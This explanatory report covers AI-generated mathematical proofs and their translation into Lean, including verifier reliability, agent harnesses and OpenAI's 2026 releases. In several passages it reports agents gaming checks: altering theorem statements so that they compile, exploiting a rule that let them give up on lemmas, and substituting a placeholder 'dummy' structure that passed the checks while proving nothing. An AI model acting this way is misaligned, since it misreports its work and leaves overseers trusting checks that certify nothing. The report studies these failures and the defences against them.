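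Experts can compare the two versions directly, but they don't always agree. Zhang and colleagues had three people review the same 59 translations, and each pair of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the cases both had judged. They disagreed, for example, about whether a statement should spell out a property that Lean's types already guarantee.

### How often do AI translations keep the meaning?

Three recent projects measured how many translations compile and how many also have the right meaning. Zhang and colleagues gave 227 textbook statements to an agent built on GPT-5.2. Chen and colleagues tested Turing Agent on Formal TCS Bench, a set of 143 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. Formal TCS Bench appears to be the benchmark that *FormalTCS* (2026) introduces, whose reference proofs average almost 1,900 lines. In *AIProver*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used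 771 examples with no known Lean version online to test a system that translates theorems and their proofs.

| System | Compiled | Judged to have the right meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 agent | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| Turing Agent with GLM-5.3 | 97.2% | 57.3% |
| Turing Agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.3% | 61.5% |
| AIProver's base model, starting harness | 57.6% | 15.7% |
| AIProver | 94.8% | 36.7% |
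| Claude Code | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| Claude Code with AIProver | 100.0% | 79.8% |

The last four rows aren't comparable with the first three. In the last four, an attempt counts as a success only if the proof is also complete, but each theorem gets four attempts. Someone using AIProver in practice would still have to work out which of the four attempts was right.

In every row, a large share of the translations that Lean accepts have the wrong meaning or, in AIProver's tests, an unfinished proof. This is partly because a system working from Lean's error messages revises its code to make it compile, and it can remove an error by changing what the theorem claims. Zhang and colleagues found that these messages accounted for most of the agent's gain in compilation, but that nearly half of the gain consisted of statements that failed the check on meaning.

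AIProver's training is designed to discourage this. The reward depends on Lean's check and on a test of whether the theorem is equivalent to a reference statement. A finished proof of the wrong theorem scores 0.30, less than the 0.50 for an unfinished proof of the right one. Jana and colleagues then alternated between training the model and having a coding agent rewrite its harness. The new harness alone raised the success rate from 15.7% to 22.6%, and training accounted for most of the remaining gain.

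Newer models seem to do much better on textbook statements. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, accepted 83% of the one-shot translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own. A closer review classified only four of the 54 rejected translations as real errors. Claude Opus 5.5 took part in that review, so it was partly assessing its own work. But Lean proved nine pairs of translations equivalent after GPT-5.2 had accepted one and rejected the other, so GPT-5.2 must have misjudged one translation in each pair.

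### The fallible verifier returns

Language models supplied all the scores in the table. GPT-6.1 Sol scored Turing Agent's translations, because BEq+ might not have found an equivalence proof in time even for a correct translation. For AIProver, two models each compared the Lean version with any existing formal proof in another language. Each also compared a back-translation of the Lean version with the original prose.

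A formal system that writes its own statements still depends on a language-model verifier, which can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured the reliability of their verifier, which accepts a translation only if both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro approve it. It agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 54 of 59 translations. It accepted 46, two of which the reviewers considered unfaithful. Its rejections were less reliable, and about a fifth of them were wrong.

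A judge that searches for specific kinds of error can raise many false alarms. In Ammanamanchi and colleagues' test on 92 benchmark problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known faults, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

Turing Agent revises a statement until both Lean and a reviewing model accept it, so repeated attempts give the reviewing model more chances to make a mistake, as they do in a prose loop.

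But the judge only has to compare one statement and its definitions with the original, whereas a prose verifier has to follow every step of an argument that may run to fifty pages. A mathematician can often do the comparison in an afternoon, so it is much better to rely on a fallible check here than for the whole proof.

### Is trusting Lean an appeal to authority?

In the Proofs and Prompts essay, Benjamin Friedman objects that trusting Lean is basically an appeal to authority. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who refuses to be convinced without good reason. Friedman accepts that Lean automates the sceptic's part. But mathematicians also improve their understanding by playing that part themselves, and a certificate from Lean doesn't do this for them.

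De Moura takes nearly the opposite view in his Lean slides. He presents machine-checked proof as a way to avoid accepting claims "on faith or authority", since it no longer matters who wrote the proof. Anyone with a computer can download the proof, list its axioms and run it through several kernels, but nobody can repeat a famous referee's judgement in this way.

The reply answers the charge of authority but not Friedman's point about understanding. Rerunning the check gives a reader good evidence that the theorem is true, but the reader may still not know why. Readers who don't rerun it rely on other people, as is normal in mathematics. Granville (2023), in *Proof in the Time of Machines*, points out that working mathematicians build on a literature that they "assume and hope is correct". Relying on a check that any doubter can repeat requires less trust than that.

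Rerunning the check doesn't test whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem, so anyone who doubts the result has to read the statement themselves. Liehr and colleagues report that learning to read Lean takes much less time than learning to write proofs in it. Their group practised with a game in which a language model produced two Lean versions of the same theorem, one with a subtle error, and the players had to find it.

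## How are prose proofs turned into formal ones, and what is left for people to judge?

Several of the best-known AI proofs of 2026 exist in two versions. A model first found an argument in prose, and agents then translated it into Lean. The translation usually has four steps:

1. Someone fixes the formal statement of the theorem and checks that it has the intended meaning.
2. An agent splits the prose proof into lemmas and states each one in Lean, with `sorry` in place of its proof.
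3. Other agents prove the lemmas, beginning with those that don't depend on anything unproved.
4. The harness assembles the pieces, and Lean checks that they prove the statement from step 1.

A research paper may need hundreds of lemmas, and a change to one definition can break proofs that other agents have already finished.

### From Aletheia's solution to 8,513 lines of Lean

Erdős Problem 1051, which Aletheia solved, concerns infinite sums of the form

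1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + 1/(a₃a₄) + …

where each a is a whole number. If the a's grow fast enough, the sum is irrational. Mathematicians later published a paper with much more general results. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, describe a harness that translated the paper's four main theorems into Lean. They call Problem 1051 itself the easy part.

LeanMarathon keeps everything in one Lean file, called the blueprint, which pairs each formal statement with a prose version and a prose proof. Four kinds of agent, all running on GPT-5.5, work on this file.

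| Agent | Task | What it may edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blueprinter | Splits the paper into lemmas | The whole first draft |
| Target-reviewer | Compares the main theorems with the statements that people supplied | Nothing |
| Worker | Proves one lemma | That lemma's proof and prose, plus helper lemmas just before it |
| Refiner | Repairs lemmas that are false or badly stated | The connected group of lemmas that the fault affects |

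Before trying to prove a lemma, a worker compares the Lean statement with the prose and, where possible, tests it on easy cases. If the worker finds a problem, it reports the lemma instead of proving it. The worker can't change the formal statement, so it can't weaken the lemma to get a proof. A program checks every submission and rejects any lemma that no later result uses, because an agent that proves such lemmas is probably no longer following the paper.

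The finished file has 8,513 lines and contains proofs of 111 lemmas and theorems, with no `sorry`. The run took about three days and used $257 worth of tokens. All 16 fault reports concerned two difficult parts of the paper.

One report exposed a gap in the published proof. The proof picks an index R and finds the last earlier index P where a_P is less than e^P. It then assumes that aₙ is at least eⁿ for every n from P + 1 to R + 1. The choice of P guarantees this for the indices between P and R, and the choice of R guarantees it for R + 1, but nothing guarantees it at R itself. The refiner repaired the argument by allowing P to equal R, so that the range begins at R + 1 when a_R is less than e^R. The Lean proof therefore certifies the theorem, but not the paper as published.

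An earlier version of the harness ran for about twelve days on the same paper and proved none of the main theorems. Its refiner had no access to the paper, so when workers got stuck, it invented machinery that the paper didn't use. Workers could also give up on a lemma if they estimated that the proof would be too long, and they exploited this rule. Zhang and colleagues fixed both faults before the successful run, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

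The team also translated a paper on primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. One proof of about 62 lines of prose became about 84 separate results in Lean. Most of the expansion came where the paper relied on standard probability and analysis, rather than in the number theory, which was written out carefully. The phrase "a routine calculation" became about 14 lemmas, and "an induction gives" became 22 results. A prose verifier has to decide whether phrases like these hide a gap. Here they left out many steps, but the steps could be filled in.

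### When the library lacks the background

LeanMarathon failed on OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, which uses deep number theory that Mathlib mostly lacks. The agents needed number fields, which are number systems that extend the fractions, but they defined a dummy record filled with placeholder values instead. The file compiled and passed the harness's checks, although this part of it proved nothing about actual number fields. The run then stalled because later steps needed properties that the dummy didn't have.

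Another effort did complete the formalisation. According to Epoch AI, the prose proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relies on a deep theorem that nobody had formalised. Later proofs that need the same theorem may be able to reuse that code, but the first team to need it has to write it.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

Prose proofs arrived faster than Lean proofs in OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026, which covered 372 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised to add formal proofs as it obtained them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a warning from the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

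On October 10, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs and about 216 did not. Leech and colleagues noted that, even for the 42%, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

The sign error in one of the three papers that OpenAI withdrew also invalidated a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error spread in the same way as a false fact in Danus's graph.

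Other papers in the collection also depend on one another. One 62-page paper addresses a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, arguing that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release. Leech and colleagues listed both as unconfirmed, so the theorem would have remained unconfirmed even if a referee had approved the whole paper.

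Coverage was better in theoretical computer science. When Chen and colleagues chose test problems for Turing Agent, they counted 121 from this field, and all but 22 were fully verified. That is about 82%, compared with 42% for the whole collection in October. OpenAI may have added many proofs in the meantime, or this field may suit Lean better than fields such as geometry.

### What Turing Agent had to add

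Chen and colleagues report in detail on three of the 22 problems, which Turing Agent completed using DeepSeek models. The amount of new work varied greatly.

The first problem concerns formulas in which the order of multiplication matters. For example, xy − yx is zero for all ordinary numbers but not for all matrices, so testing whether such a formula is always zero requires substituting matrices. The problem is to find one set of matrices that gives a nonzero result for every nonzero formula up to a given size.

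OpenAI's Lean code already contained the main theorem for number systems of characteristic zero, such as the fractions, but it represented formulas differently from the target statement. Turing Agent planned eight lemmas, found that the existing theorem made them unnecessary, and connected the two representations. But the original problem is about positive characteristic, meaning systems in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. The Lean theorem doesn't cover them, so counting this problem as complete is generous.

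The second problem is about random hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. The theorem bounds how much a property of the network can vary, based on how sensitive that property is to single links. OpenAI had formalised the definitions and an outline but left one lemma unfinished. Turing Agent proved 27 auxiliary results to complete the theorem.

At one point, a large sum over sets of links repeatedly made Lean time out. Turing Agent got past this by proving a more general fact. For any L > 0 and any finite lists of non-negative numbers aᵢ and bᵢ,

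(sum of bᵢ over those i with aᵢ > L) ≤ (1/L) × (sum of all aᵢbᵢ).

This holds because aᵢ/L is greater than 1 for every term on the left. The general version was easier for Lean to check because it didn't mention hypergraphs.

The third problem needed the most work. Someone adds random logical conditions, each on three of n true-or-false variables, until no assignment satisfies them all. The theorem is that the variance of the number of conditions needed is at most a constant times n. OpenAI's Lean code proved a weaker bound with an extra factor of log n. To remove that factor, Turing Agent had to formalise a different way of measuring how close the remaining assignments are to elimination. The complete proof has 108 auxiliary results.

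After Lean has checked a proof, a language model compares it with the prose and flags steps that are missing or arguments that have been replaced. As with Magenta, readers therefore rely on a model's judgement that the Lean proof follows the paper's own argument.

### Which came first, the prose or the Lean?

For most of the major results of 2026, the prose proof came before the formal one. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the arguments for the company's August results, people worked with it to prepare manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. Finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens.

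OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), they found the proof on October 18 and had it formalized in Lean the next day.

Decades-old proofs can also be formalized. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries, and its human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean version on October 26. Dozens of AI agents had produced it in 24 days, directed by the company's staff. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The Lean version is reassuring about a theorem that mathematicians had relied on for decades, but the errors raise some doubt about how well very long proofs are refereed.

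On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, 2026). The release doesn't show whether Claude found the proof in Lean, but Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, which suggests that at least the plan was developed in ordinary mathematics.

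The Lean community reports in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks. The extra checks were worthwhile given the kernel bugs of the previous summer. A version with only 76,000 lines followed on November 25. Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks confirmed both versions.

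| Result | First known form of the argument | Lean version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit-distance conjecture, May 20 | AI proof in prose | Later, 1.2 million lines |
| OpenAI's ten problems, August 1 | AI proofs in prose | Written afterwards by the same model |
| Local smoothing, October 18 | AI proof in prose | One day later |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Human proofs in prose | October 26, after 24 days' work |
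| Riemann hypothesis, November 20 | Unclear | 17 million lines, then 76,000 |

### Is a prose check still enough?

When Mathlib has the necessary background, formalisation is cheap enough that stopping at a prose check is hard to justify. LeanMarathon's three runs cost between $189 and $624 each. Writing and checking prose proofs with ProofCouncil cost an average of about $350 per problem, so translating a proof into Lean may cost about as much as finding it. If other people will build on the theorem, that is a small price for removing most of the doubt about its proof.

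A prose check is still a useful first filter. Attempting to translate all 212 answers that Aletheia's verifier approved in the Erdős study would cost about $54,000, at $257 each, and most of that money would be spent on flawed proofs. It is also hard to tell why a translation failed, since the proof may be wrong, the library may lack a theorem it needs, or the agents may have lost track of the argument.

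Formalisation is still slow or blocked where a proof depends on large areas of mathematics that nobody has put into Lean, as the unit-distance proof did. In these fields, a prose check may be the only check available for a while, and readers should judge the result with that in mind. The delay is getting shorter, though. A year earlier, few people would have expected a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days.

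### Novelty and credit

A formal proof settles whether a result is proved, but it doesn't show whether an AI system proved the result or merely retrieved it, though Zhang and colleagues write that it does. A model could translate a published argument into Lean, and the kernel would accept it. Most of the Erdős problems that Aletheia answered correctly already had solutions, and a Lean certificate wouldn't have revealed that.

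People also have to judge who deserves credit, because a proof can be new and still owe its main idea to someone else. A Lean file records which library theorems a proof uses, but not who first came up with the method. After consulting an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, OpenAI has committed to better citations in future releases.

In the essay Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman objects to OpenAI listing itself as the author of all 722 papers. Friedman says treating a company as an author is highly unusual in mathematics, and sees the choice as a way to show off the product. Company authorship also leaves readers with no named mathematician to ask about a doubtful step or a missing citation. DeepMind's mathematicians took the opposite view of authorship with the eigenweights paper.

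Credit is a large part of why some mathematicians do the work. Quanta Magazine describes how van Doorn, who works on Erdős problems alongside a day job, returned to unfinished projects in October 2025. He thought AI might soon be better at mathematics than he was, and he wanted the results to be his own.

### Importance

Lean's output is the same for a major theorem as for a trivial one. One paper in OpenAI's October release concerned the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which control how evenly the primes are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously been able to exclude any strip of fixed width.

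Leech and colleagues rated the significance of this result as unprecedented if true, but its originality much lower. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Its prose proof takes 199 pages. Leech and colleagues trusted the Lean version more readily than most because its statement is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

Six weeks later, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis made the 7/8 theorem a weaker special case. The Lean certificate was still valid, but the theorem had lost most of its importance. Number theorists will have to judge whether the method is still worth studying.

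### Understanding

Friedman uses an example from David Bessis's book *Mathematica* to show how doubting a claim can lead to understanding it. A straight line can meet a circle in at most two points. Someone who doubts this can try to picture a line that meets a circle three times, and will see why the claim is true when they fail. A program could confirm the claim without giving anyone that experience.

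Others, including de Moura, are content with a checked result, at least for some purposes. Zhang and colleagues call machine-checked proof the strongest available guarantee that an AI's proof is correct rather than just plausible. A checked proof is probably enough for someone who only wants to use the theorem. Many published results assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and their authors can now drop that assumption without reading 17 million lines of Lean.

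Zhang and colleagues also think that formal proofs could help with understanding. Since a Lean proof contains every step, a model could translate it back into prose at several levels of detail, from a one-page outline to a full derivation. This is plausible, but most readers don't lack detail, and someone would still have to decide which of the 84 results behind a 62-line proof contain the main idea.

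Agents may also make choices that suit Lean better than they suit a reader. Chen and colleagues observed that Turing Agent sometimes replaces a construction in the original proof with one that is easier to check. For example, suppose a proof needs a number C at least as large as two non-negative numbers A and B. A mathematician would take the larger of the two, but an agent might take A + B + 1, because Lean's arithmetic tactics handle it more easily. This choice is harmless, but a long proof full of such choices could obscure the reasons behind the argument. In other cases, the agent may find a simpler proof than the original.

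For now, people do most of the explaining. After OpenAI's model disproved the unit-distance conjecture, outside mathematicians checked the proof and, as OpenAI reports, wrote a companion paper explaining the argument and its significance. OpenAI also plans to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results. With 372 problems in a single release, mathematicians will have to choose which proofs deserve that effort.
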